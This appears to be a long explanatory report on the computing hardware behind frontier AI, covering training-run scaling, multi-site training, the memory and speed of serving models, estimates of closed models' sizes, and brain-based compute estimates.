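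Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* argues that companies can't keep this up for long. He estimates that a company typically needs 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the benefit of letting a model do 100 times as much computation when it answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* replies that the data behind this estimate is thin. In any case, companies have also gone back to larger pretraining runs. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has fixed its problems with pretraining, and the estimate for Mythos is more than twice Grok 4's total.

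The final training run also uses only a small part of the computing needed to develop a model. Companies first test methods at smaller scale, generate data and train models they never release. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and Denain and Wu estimate that about 10% of that spending went on the final runs for released models. They found that the share was 12% for Z.ai and 23% for MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. A competitor that learned which methods worked could therefore skip most of the expense.

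### Why one site is often unnecessary

In pretraining, all the chips have to combine their results after every step. Llama 3, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, took about six seconds per step. If Meta had split the run between two sites, the sites might have had to exchange about 1.6 terabytes after each step, ideally within a second. That would take a connection of about 13 terabits a second, thousands of times faster than a good office line.

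Reinforcement learning needs much less communication. Many copies of the model attempt tasks separately, and each attempt is text, usually less than a megabyte. The sites that produce the attempts send them to the site that updates the weights, which occasionally sends back new weights. Sending a terabyte of weights takes 80 seconds at 100 gigabits a second. Small experiments and data generation need even less communication between sites.

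The attempts also use chips inefficiently, because a model writes one token at a time and the chip spends most of the time fetching weights from memory. Denain and Wu assume that chips reach only 5% to 20% of their top speed in reinforcement learning, compared with 15% to 35% in pretraining. Reinforcement learning can therefore need several times as many chips as pretraining for the same number of operations, but those chips don't all have to be in one place.

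Companies are also learning to spread pretraining itself across data centres, partly because it's hard to get enough electricity to a single place. OODA Loop's *xAI's Colossus 2* calls Google the master of this, and Microsoft designed its newest sites to train models jointly across several regions.

In *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, Lockwood (2026), who worked on a huge training cluster at Microsoft, thinks that companies are finishing giant sites mainly because they planned them years ago, when bigger pretraining runs looked like the only way forward. In data from a couple of dozen recent training runs, Lockwood found that developers preferred to train medium-sized models for hours or days. Short runs are easier to staff, and the company loses less if one goes wrong.

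This is good evidence about ordinary commercial training but weaker evidence about the largest models, because Lockwood doesn't say whose runs they were. If the outside estimate is right, training Mythos took about 300 megawatts of chips for three months, which is still far less than the largest sites can supply.

### What could slow the growth

Training computation has grown partly because runs have become longer, but they will soon stop getting longer. A company that wants a model by a certain date can start early and have more time, or start later with better chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a steady exponential rate of r a year, the effective computation of a run of L years ending on that date is proportional to L × e^(−rL), which is greatest when L = 1/r.

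Epoch AI assumes that hardware improves 1.35-fold a year and software threefold. At those rates, the best length for a training run is 8.6 months. If software improved sixfold a year instead, it would be under six months. Training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year and should reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027. If runs then stopped getting longer, the growth in training computation would fall from fivefold a year to about 3.6-fold, unless companies added chips faster to compensate.

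The supply of chips is a harder limit. Epoch AI's 2025 report *AI in 2030* estimated that one frontier training run used about 2.5% of the world's AI computing power while it lasted. If the computing power used for a run grows fivefold a year and the world's total grows two- to threefold, one run would need every AI chip in the world within about four to seven years. Growth in training runs has to slow before then, because companies also need chips to serve their customers.

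For now, the leading companies can increase their computing power faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and quadruple their computing power each year while the world's triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they could keep quadrupling it only if the whole industry more than doubled its spending every year, from a level already near $1 trillion.

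Each AI chip also needs stacks of fast memory beside it, so a shortage of these stacks delays finished chips just as a shortage of processors would. Memory speed is also improving more slowly than arithmetic speed. According to *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum post, Nvidia's Rubin chips do 3.5 times as much arithmetic as the earlier GB200, but each memory stack is only 2.75 times as fast. If memory keeps falling behind, chips will spend more of their time waiting for data.

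Limited electricity supply has caused delays, but companies have found ways to work around it. xAI ran Colossus 1 partly on mobile generators because the local grid couldn't supply enough power, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was designed to start on its own gas power. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* forecasts that AI data centres in the US will use 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Local opposition may be harder to work around. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that Lordstown, Ohio, where OpenAI has a site, has banned further data centres.

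People disagree about whether money will be the first limit on computing power. The Information describes capital as the main bottleneck, citing an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion. In June, Epoch AI projected that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, which would leave them more dependent on borrowing. But Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) looked at Anthropic's expansion and concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter, and its spending is growing fourfold a year. Its revenue has grown even faster, but the expansion looks affordable only as long as that continues.

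Forecasts for the next few years differ mainly in how much they allow for these limits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calculates that fivefold annual growth until 2030 would make training runs about 3,000 times larger. *AI in 2030* projects an increase of about 1,000 times and argues that generated data can make up for a shortage of human writing. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* gives a more cautious forecast of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2031, some 400 times Grok 4's run. By then, it projects, developers would have only a fifteenth of the text they would ideally use.

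A slowdown in hardware would probably slow software too. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* describes a review which found that the most important algorithmic advances needed a lot of computation to develop and test. Progress wouldn't necessarily stop, though. Ho points out that models improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training computation, and thinks better data is the most likely reason.

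## Hardware needed to run one copy of a frontier model

Training a frontier model can take 100,000 chips several months, but eight chips can be enough to run the result.

### What happens when a model answers

When someone sends a prompt, the chips first process all its tokens at the same time. For each token, they store a set of numbers to use when processing later tokens. Without this store, called the KV cache, the chips would have to process the whole text again for every new token.

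The model then writes its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the chips read the weights and the record from memory, do the arithmetic and add the new token to the record. An answer of 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words, takes 1,000 of these steps.

How quickly a model reads a prompt depends mainly on how fast the chips do arithmetic, because they fetch each weight once and use it on thousands of tokens. When the model writes, the chips fetch the weights again for every step and use them on only one token per conversation, so they spend most of their time moving data. According to *What is your GPU*, an explainer from the Belgian chip research institute imec, writing speed almost always depends on memory speed.

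### Calculating memory and speed

Many recent models are "mixtures of experts". Most of their weights belong to groups called experts, and the model uses only a few of these groups for each token. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a trillion weights but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token. Using fewer weights reduces the amount of arithmetic, but all trillion still have to be in memory because the next token may need different experts.

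The memory needed also depends on how precisely the machine stores each weight. A weight takes two bytes at 16 bits, one byte at 8 bits and half a byte at 4 bits. In May 2026, Epoch AI analyzed Kimi K2.6 running at 4 bits on the GB200 version of Nvidia's 72-chip rack. The table shows the formulas and results.

| Quantity | Formula | Kimi K2.6 on one rack |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for the weights | Weights × bytes per weight | 1 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 500 gigabytes |
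| Operations per token | 2 × active weights | 2 × 32 billion = 64 billion |
| Time to read all the weights | Memory for the weights ÷ memory speed | 500 gigabytes ÷ 576 terabytes per second = 0.87 milliseconds |
| Time for one token's arithmetic | Operations ÷ arithmetic speed | 64 billion ÷ (7.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s) = 0.00009 milliseconds |

The chips can read and calculate at the same time, so a step takes about as long as the slower of the two. Here, reading takes almost 10,000 times as long as calculating. The table's operation count excludes the work of consulting the record, which is small for short conversations.

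The rack has far more memory than this model needs. Nvidia's *GB200 NVL72* lists 13.4 terabytes, and the weights take up less than 4% of that. A server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips is enough. According to Exxact's *NVIDIA Blackwell Deployments*, a computer seller's guide, such a server has up to 1.5 terabytes of memory and reads it at up to 64 terabytes per second. The weights would leave a terabyte free, and reading them would take 7.8 milliseconds, which allows at most 128 steps a second. Even eight H100s, with 640 gigabytes in total, could hold the model.

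Real machines are slower than their specifications. Epoch AI compared its formulas with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same basic design. The formulas fit best when they assumed that the machines reached 30% of their rated memory speed and lost another 5 milliseconds at each step. At those rates, the eight-chip server would take about 31 milliseconds per step and write 32 tokens a second. Epoch AI considers roughly 35 tokens a second the slowest speed users find acceptable, so one server is nearly fast enough even without the usual techniques for speeding it up.

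Larger models need more memory in direct proportion.

| Weights | Memory at 8 bits | Memory at 4 bits | Hardware that holds the weights at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 1 terabyte | 0.5 terabytes | One eight-chip server |
| 2 trillion | 2 terabytes | 1 terabyte | One eight-chip server |
| 5 trillion | 5 terabytes | 2.5 terabytes | Two eight-chip servers, or part of a rack |
| 10 trillion | 10 terabytes | 5 terabytes | One rack |
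| 100 trillion | 100 terabytes | 50 terabytes | Four racks |

A model with 10 trillion weights at 4 bits each would leave more than 8 terabytes of a GB200 rack's memory free for records of conversations. It would also fit at 8 bits. At 16 bits it would need 20 terabytes, which is all the memory that NVIDIA's *GB300 NVL72* lists for the newer rack, leaving no room for those records.

### Models too large for one rack

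A rack is a natural limit on how widely to spread the experts in each layer of a mixture-of-experts model. Engineers usually put different experts on different chips, so at every layer any chip may have to send data to any other. Inside a rack, all 72 chips can do this at full speed. In *Reiner Pope*, an April 2026 lecture on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Pope, who heads the chip start-up MatX, says the connections between racks are typically about eight times slower. If engineers spread each layer's experts over two racks, half the data would have to use these slower connections.

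Pope solves this by dividing the model by layers instead. One rack computes the first layers and passes its results to the next rack, which computes the following ones. Much less data then travels between racks. Each transfer adds perhaps a few milliseconds to every token, though Pope warns that this guess could be wrong by a factor of ten.

A model too big for one rack therefore needs a few racks, not a building full of them. In 2024, Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, considered a model with about 100 trillion weights, some 50 times as many as GPT-4. He thought the hardware of the time could run it at 10 to 20 tokens a second for about $3,000 per million tokens. Kimi K2.6 costs $4 per million tokens. As models grew, they would become too expensive for nearly all customers long before they became too big to run.

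### Why more chips stop making a copy faster

Reading the weights takes most of the time, so dividing them among more chips makes each step faster by giving each chip less to read. But the chips work on parts of the same calculation and have to combine their results several times in every layer, which takes longer with more chips.

*Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) calculates how many chips make one copy run fastest. In a simple version of its model, the time spent reading from memory is inversely proportional to the number of chips, while the time spent on communication grows roughly with the square root of that number. Past a certain number, adding chips therefore makes the copy slower. For Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, the calculated optimum is 26 H100s, which could write at most 234 tokens a second. For GPT-4, the optimum is 173 H100s and the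 maximum speed is 56 tokens a second, based on a leaked description of the model's design.

The same calculation implies that the minimum time per token grows roughly with the square root of the number of weights, at least for models that use all their weights on every token. Google's measurements of its PaLM models fit this well. The versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights had minimum times of 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token.

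Communication between chips limits how much a huge data centre can speed up a single copy. GPT-4 would have run fastest on fewer than 200 chips, and another 100,000 could only have run more copies. Newer chips and 4-bit weights change these numbers, but they don't remove the limit.

Engineers can make a large model write faster with speculative decoding. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one step, much as it reads a prompt. When the guesses are right, the large model gets several tokens for one reading of its weights. Epoch AI estimates that the best versions triple the speed of writing when the number of users stays the same. Total output increases by a smaller factor, about 1.6 to 2, because the method doesn't help with reading prompts.

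### Why one rack serves many users

A rack that serves one person spends nearly all its time reading the model's weights from memory, while its arithmetic units sit idle. The rack can use them by working on many conversations at once, which is called batching. The chips read the weights and use them to produce the next token of every conversation in the batch. Serving ten users takes barely more reading than serving one, so each token costs about a tenth as much. Pope says serving people one at a time can cost a thousand times more than batching.

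The machine starts a new batch at regular intervals. Pope compares this to a train that leaves every 20 milliseconds, whether or not it is full. A request that just misses one batch waits for the next, so it gets its first token after 40 milliseconds at worst. The interval is based on how long the chips take to read their entire memory once, which is 23 milliseconds for a GB200 rack. A longer interval would give them time to read the same data twice, which would be pointless.

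Batching stops helping once the arithmetic takes as long as reading from memory. For Kimi K2.6, Epoch AI estimates that this happens at about 870 users per rack, if each sends a prompt of 8,000 tokens and receives an answer of 1,000. The table shows the results of its formula for other numbers of users, assuming perfectly efficient hardware and no speculative decoding.

| Users at once | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second for the whole rack |
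|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 10 | 1,150 | 11,500 |
| 100 | 1,090 | 109,000 |
| 870 | 770 | 667,000 |
| 2,000 | 330 | 667,000 |
| 10,000 | 67 | 667,000 |

A single user gets less than 0.2% of what the rack could produce. Going from one user to 870 raises total output almost 600-fold and cuts each user's speed by only a third. Beyond 870, total output stays the same and each new user slows down the others. This is why AI companies can charge more for faster service. Patel mentions a "fast mode" that costs six times as much for 2.5 times the speed, and Pope explains that the main difference is a smaller batch.

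The speeds at the top of the table are unrealistic, because the 5 milliseconds lost at each step would keep a single user below 200 tokens a second. But with few users, the chips can skip the experts that nobody needs, which the table doesn't account for. If a model uses one expert in 32 for each token, chosen at random, one user needs 3% of the experts at each step, 22 users need half and 100 users need 96%.

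Pope's estimate of a good batch is larger, at 2,000 or more conversations. It is based on Nvidia's chips doing about 300 multiplications in the time they take to read one weight. A model that uses one weight in eight on each token therefore needs a batch of at least 300 × 8 = 2,400 to keep the arithmetic units busy. The estimate leaves out the arithmetic for reading prompts, which is the main reason Epoch AI's figure is lower.

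A popular service can easily fill batches of this size. Pope calculates that 2,000 conversations at his pace come to about 128,000 tokens a second, roughly a thousandth of the traffic that Google has reported for its Gemini models. An AI that ran hundreds of copies of itself could also fill a batch without any customers. Someone can still run a large model alone, but this wastes nearly all of the rack's capacity and makes each token expensive.

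### How long conversations reduce the number

Every user in a batch shares the same weights, but each conversation has its own record, which the chips have to read in full for every new token. For Kimi K2.6, the record takes about 35 kilobytes per token, or 280 megabytes for a prompt of 8,000 tokens and 4.5 gigabytes for 128,000 tokens. With about 110 conversations of the longer length, the chips spend as much time reading records as reading weights.

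Long conversations also need more arithmetic, because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones. Doubling the length of a prompt quadruples this part of the work. Batching therefore stops helping at a smaller number of users. Epoch AI finds that this number falls from 870 to 130 with prompts of 25,000 tokens, which are typical when AI works as a programming agent.

Epoch AI also estimated the total output of the world's GB200 and GB300 racks if they all ran Kimi K2.6, allowing for real-world inefficiencies and speculative decoding. Dividing that total by the number of racks, about 47,000, gives the average output per rack. The last column shows how many copies one rack could run at 35 tokens a second each.

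| Length of prompt | Memory for each record | Output of an average rack | Copies per rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 0.3 gigabytes | 425,000 tokens per second | 12,000 |
| 25,000 tokens | 0.9 gigabytes | 128,000 tokens per second | 3,600 |
| 128,000 tokens | 4.5 gigabytes | 11,000 tokens per second | 300 |

Going from short prompts to very long ones cuts the number of copies the rack can run by a factor of 40. The figure in the last row is probably too low for an agent that works on one task for hours, because Epoch AI assumes that the rack processes the whole prompt again for each 1,000-token answer. A machine that keeps the agent's record in memory has to process only what is new.

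Memory is rarely the limit on a rack. With Kimi K2.6's weights loaded, a GB200 rack has room for about 2,900 conversation records of 128,000 tokens each, an eight-chip B200 server for about 220, and eight H100s for about 30. But Kimi K2.6 compresses its records heavily, which takes more arithmetic. A model without such compression would need much more memory for each conversation, and nobody outside the leading companies knows how their models store these records.

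### How large the leading closed models are

The calculations for Kimi K2.6 are possible because Moonshot publishes the model's size. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their leading models, so outsiders have to infer them from leaks and from the models' speed, price and which factual questions they answer correctly.

Models grew from 117 million weights in GPT-1 to 175 billion in GPT-3 and an estimated 1.8 trillion in GPT-4, then shrank. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion weights and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion. OpenAI was serving GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens a second for $10 per million tokens. GPT-4 Turbo ran at 55 tokens a second at most and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. Erdil calculated that only a much smaller model could be as fast and cheap as GPT-4o,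 though he thought his figure for its size could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

Erdil's main explanation is that ChatGPT brought in far more users than companies had expected, so the cost of running a model began to matter more than the cost of training it. A company can train a small model on more text than would be efficient if only training costs mattered, and then save money on every answer. It can also train the small model to imitate a larger one. Research published in 2022 had already shown that earlier models were too large for the amount of text they were trained on. Models that reason at length before answering gave companies another reason to want cheap, fast tokens.

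He expected models to stop shrinking, and gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models would have more weights than GPT-4. In the April 2026 lecture, Patel says models much larger than GPT-4 had appeared only in the previous six months, and asks whether companies had been waiting for racks with enough memory. Pope thinks memory size was not the obstacle, since engineers can divide a model's layers among racks. A bigger advantage of the new racks is that 72 chips can read the weights in parallel, compared with eight in older servers, so a large model can answer quickly.

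Musk has been the most open about model sizes. In April he claimed that Grok 4.20 had half a trillion weights, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet about one trillion and Claude Opus about five trillion, according to the technology blog alby13 (2026). He should know the size of his own company's model, but he may be guessing about a competitor's. He also listed models with 6 and 10 trillion weights among those in training (BASENOR, *SpaceXAI Colossus 2 Is Training 7 AI Models at Once*, 2026). In July he said that a 2-trillion-weight model was nearly finished and would improve on the 1.5-trillion-weight Grok 4.5 (BASENOR, *xAI's 2T Model*, 2026).

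BizTechReports' *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up* (2026) reports a much lower estimate from the consultancy Omdia, which says the number of weights in the largest models has grown only about 5% a year since 2021, or less than 30% in total. That figure could result from a long period of shrinking followed by a recovery, but would be hard to reconcile with a Claude Opus of five trillion weights.

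### Estimating size from obscure facts

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tried to estimate the size of closed models by testing their knowledge of obscure facts. A model has to store a fact like the opening date of a little-known museum, because it can't work the date out by reasoning. Earlier research suggests that each weight can hold only about 2 to 4 bits of such knowledge, so a model that knows more obscure facts should have more weights.

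Li, chief scientist at the start-up Pine AI, assembled 1,400 questions in seven levels of difficulty. Some of the hardest are about the research fields of rarely cited computer scientists. Across 93 open-weight models of known size, scores rose by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the number of weights. Li used this relationship to estimate a closed model's size from its score. He tested the method by leaving out one open model at a time and estimating its size from the others, and the median error was a factor of 1.5.

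*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) tested how well models recall scholarly references and independently found that recall improves with model size. But recall depends just as much on how often a topic appears in the training data, which is a weakness of Li's method. If a company filtered obscure web pages out of its training data, the method would underestimate the size of its model.

The first version of Li's paper estimated that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, had 9.7 trillion weights. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, a forum post by two researchers who repeated the analysis, found two serious mistakes. The first was that Li subtracted points for wrong answers, but his program counted any negative score on a level as zero, although the paper said it didn't. This raised the scores of small models, which guess a lot, so scores appeared to rise more slowly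 with size and a high score seemed to require an enormous model. The second was that 131 of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers in the answer key.

Correcting both mistakes reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 to 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% range from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. The critics didn't trust that number either, and took the change as evidence that the method was unreliable. Li replied that he and an AI agent had produced the paper in about four days, and that different scoring choices gave estimates from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion. He accepted that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models".

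Li's revised version no longer deducts points for wrong answers, leaves out 89 faulty questions and gives ranges. The table shows some of these ranges, with the memory each implies at 4 bits per weight.

| Model | Best estimate of weights | 90% range | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion | 0.8 to 7.6 terabytes |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5 trillion | 1.1 to 11.2 trillion | 0.6 to 5.6 terabytes |
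| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.0 trillion | 0.9 to 9.6 trillion | 0.5 to 4.8 terabytes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.6 trillion | 0.5 to 5.1 trillion | 0.3 to 2.6 terabytes |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.7 trillion | 0.2 to 2.2 trillion | 0.1 to 1.1 terabytes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.2 trillion | 0.07 to 0.8 trillion | 0.04 to 0.4 terabytes |

Even these wide ranges may be too narrow for the largest models, because only two of the open models used to fit the line have more than a trillion weights. The figure for Opus 4.8 is almost certainly too low, because recent versions of Opus often decline to answer when uncertain, and the test counts a refusal as missing knowledge. Li doesn't believe that Opus shrank to a seventh of its size in two versions, and treats the estimates for models that often decline to answer as minimums.

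Two rough checks suggest that the revised figures are at least the right order of magnitude. First, Li's estimate of 0.7 trillion weights for Grok 4.20 is close to the half trillion that Musk gave. Second, OpenAI charges 7.5 times as much per token for GPT-5.5 as Moonshot does for Kimi K2.6, and Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price is profit while Moonshot charges little more than its costs. GPT-5.5 would then cost nearly four times as much to run as Kimi K2.6. If running costs rose in proportion to total size, which is only loosely true, GPT-5.5 would have just under 4 trillion weights.

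GPT-5.5 would fit in a single rack at any size in Li's range. With 15.1 trillion weights, the top of the range, it would fit in one GB200 rack at 4 bits or one GB300 rack at 8 bits. At the bottom of the range, a single eight-chip server could run it at 4 bits. Li's estimates don't cover the strongest models of December 2026, which may be larger. But a GB200 rack can hold a model of up to about 26 trillion weights at 4 bits, over twice the size of the largest model Musk says his company is training.

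## Hardware estimates based on the human brain

The leading models of 2026 can run on a few servers or a rack, but AI smarter than humans might need more hardware than that, or less. One clue is the human brain, which takes up about 1.5 litres, uses about 20 watts and can do every kind of intellectual work that people do. If a computer can imitate whatever the brain does, some finite amount of computation is enough for human-level intelligence, and researchers can try to estimate that amount.

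Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, on behalf of the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He compares the problem to working out how many bricks a bridge needs by counting the bricks in an old one. That many bricks would be enough, though a better design might need fewer. The count doesn't show how to build a bridge or how many bricks the next builder will use. Similarly, a brain estimate can suggest that human-level AI doesn't need a huge machine in principle, but not what the first such AI will run on.

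### Counting the signals between neurons

Neurons send each other brief electrical pulses called spikes. When a spike reaches a synapse, the connection between two neurons, it changes how likely the second neuron is to fire. Carlsmith's main estimate multiplies the number of synapses by how often a spike reaches each one and by how many operations a computer would need to imitate the effect of each spike.

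| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the brain | 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Spikes reaching each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| Signals per second in the whole brain | 10^13 | 10^15 |
| Operations per signal | 1 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10^13 | 10^17 |

One operation is enough if a signal does little more than add a number to a running total in the next neuron, and the high figure of 100 allows for complications. A computer must also work out when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows 100 to a million FLOP/s for each of 10^11 neurons, which gives the same total range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He expects learning to fit within that range too. The brain also uses slower chemical signals, but he thinks they would add little computation because they are less frequent or less precise.

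Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the human brain, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 is necessary below 10%. One reason he considers such high figures is that some researchers have imitated single neurons with large neural networks, and doing this for the whole brain could take about 10^21 FLOP/s. But neurons are noisy and often redundant, so imitating each one may be unnecessary. He finds the arguments for a lower figure more convincing than those for a higher one.

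Later work hasn't settled on a figure. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) still uses Carlsmith's 10^15, while *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16 and notes that there is no standard way to count the brain's operations. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a range from 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.7 × 10^18.

Simulating a brain in detail takes much more hardware than matching what it can do, because an AI doesn't have to reproduce every neuron's behaviour to do a person's work. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a moderately detailed simulation of a human brain would need a cluster close in size to xAI's Colossus, and one group has already used 14,000 chips for a human-scale model. These figures are sometimes wrongly quoted as the hardware requirement for human-level AI.

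### Moravec's estimate from the eye

The roboticist Hans Moravec had earlier estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye (Moravec 1998, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*). He chose the retina because engineers had already written robot programs that did a similar job. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points in an image, ten times a second. A robot's program needed about 100 instructions to do this at one point, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take about 10^14 instructions per second.

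The weakest step is the scaling from retina to brain. Carlsmith finds that the factor could be anywhere from a thousand to a million, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use. *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec's history of his own forecasts, says he once scaled by the number of neurons and got 10^13. The retina also does more than detect edges and movement. Neural networks that predict its output more fully use 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina, which would imply 10^16 to 10^20 for the brain. Carlsmith gives this estimate little weight because those networks may use far more computation than the retina's task requires.

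In *When will computer hardware match the human brain* (1998), Moravec predicted that cheap machines would have enough computing power to match the human brain in the 2020s. He was right about the speed. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, does about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s, but when it came out nobody had the software for human-level AI.

### Comparing the estimates with today's chips

An H100 has a top speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s, so one chip matches Carlsmith's central figure. The table converts the other estimates to H100s at the same rate and adds two that allow for software being less efficient than the brain. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, raises Carlsmith's figure to about 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s for the hardest tasks, on the grounds that the brain is unusually efficient. In January 2023, the median forecast on Metaculus was that human-level AI would need 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s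 five years after its first demonstration.

| Estimate | FLOP/s | H100s at top speed |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end | 10^13 | 0.01 |
| Moravec | 10^14 | 0.1 |
| Carlsmith, central figure | 10^15 | 1 |
| *GATE* | 3 × 10^16 | 30 |
| Carlsmith, high end | 10^17 | 100 |
| Metaculus forecasters | 3 × 10^17 | 300 |
| Carlsmith, less than 10% chance of needing more | 10^21 | 1 million |

Only the last row calls for a huge data centre. It is about two thirds of Colossus 2, the largest known site.

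Today's models use surprisingly little arithmetic. Kimi K2.6 needs about 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s to write 35 tokens a second, about 1/450 of Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. Either much of the brain's computation is unnecessary for intellectual work, or the models lack something that takes a lot of computation. Models have proved famous theorems but do office work badly, which is compatible with both explanations.

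### The claim that one gaming computer would be enough

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, gave a 75% chance that one gaming computer with an RTX 4090 could run a human-level AI at human speed. He gave an 85% chance that a high-end gaming computer on sale in 2033 could run one at a fifth of human speed or faster. By "human-level" he means as good at inventing new science as the mathematician John von Neumann, and so far more capable than an ordinary professional.

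The odds apply to running the AI, not to training it. They also assume that the method for building it has been widely known for about three years, giving people time to make the software efficient. Byrnes therefore isn't predicting that the first such AI will run on a gaming computer.

Byrnes starts his estimate of speed from Carlsmith's. He thinks the evidence favours 10^14 synapses and no more than 10^14 signals per second, with one operation per signal. That makes 10^14 FLOP/s, about the speed of the card. He thinks the real requirement is much lower, perhaps by a factor of 100, because programmers who understood the brain's method could write it directly instead of simulating neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers almost instantly, but it would take far longer to do so by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator.

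Byrnes admits that he has no justification for the factor of 100. In December 2025 he added an example that happens to fit it. A programmer tried to imitate the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, perfectly in software, and struggled to get the imitation to run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz computer. 1990s computers had run good-enough imitations at 25 megahertz, less than a hundredth of that clock speed.

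Memory was a harder problem, because the brain has about 100 trillion synapses and the card has only 24 gigabytes. Byrnes argued that an adult brain stores 10 gigabytes of information at most. He guessed that a compressed GPT-3 would take up 100 gigabytes and hold 100 times as much general knowledge as any person, so one person's general knowledge would take up about one gigabyte. He also guessed that such knowledge occupies a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, so the whole cortex would hold about 10 gigabytes. The card can read 10 gigabytes 100 times a second.

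In June 2024 Byrnes raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of people with extraordinary memories, such as Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. He also accepted that he had confused the information a brain holds with the capacity it needs for learning, since a learner may have to keep track of many possibilities that turn out to be false.

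He kept the same odds after both corrections, but the first one matters because a hundred gigabytes would not fit on the RTX 4090, or on the 32-gigabyte card that replaced it. The computer could keep the rest in its slower main memory, which might be good enough if, as Byrnes believes, most memories are inactive at any moment. He points out that people often need a hint before they remember something, so the brain can't be searching everything it knows all the time.

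### Objections about sparse connections and memory

Jacob Cannell, who has written at length about brains and AI hardware, accepts that the brain handles about 10^14 signals per second but thinks a graphics card could not process them that fast. The card reaches its top speed only when it multiplies large grids of numbers with few zeros. Each neuron connects to only a tiny fraction of the others, so a grid representing the brain's connections would be mostly zeros. Cannell calculates that the card would waste so much work on these zeros that it would need 10^17 FLOP/s to match the brain's signal rate.

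He thinks memory speed would be a problem even without the zeros. If an RTX 4090 has to fetch about one byte for every operation, 10^14 operations per second require 10^14 bytes per second, but the card can fetch only 10^12. By that calculation, running one brain-sized model would take 100 cards.

Cannell also thinks Byrnes's estimates of memory and operation count can't both be so low. Programs that store information very compactly usually need more computation to retrieve it. The brain may use so many synapses because this reduces the computation it needs each time it thinks.

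Byrnes replies that if the brain were saving work in this way, it should need fewer operations per thought than a compact language model. He estimates that the brain's language areas do about 3 × 10^12 operations in the third of a second it takes to have a thought. GPT-3 uses about a tenth as many to process one token and learn from it. Cannell's estimates for the two are much closer, and he adds that the brain learns language from perhaps a hundredth as much text. The comparison depends on treating one token as one thought, so it can't support a firm conclusion.

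If Cannell is right, a gaming computer is too small, but one GB200 rack can read 5.8 × 10^14 bytes per second from memory, nearly six times the speed he thinks is needed. Memory capacity would be the tighter limit. At one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, as Moravec assumed, a brain would need 100 terabytes, or about five of the newer GB300 racks. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* assumes ten times as much memory, which would take 48 racks and about 6 megawatts, less than a hundredth of the power of a one-gigawatt data centre.

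### The missing algorithm

All of these estimates assume software that uses computation about as efficiently as the brain does, and nobody knows how to write such software. Byrnes thinks this assumption is the most likely reason he would be badly wrong. Researchers might miss some principle that makes the brain efficient, make up for it with far more hardware, and not discover the principle for years.

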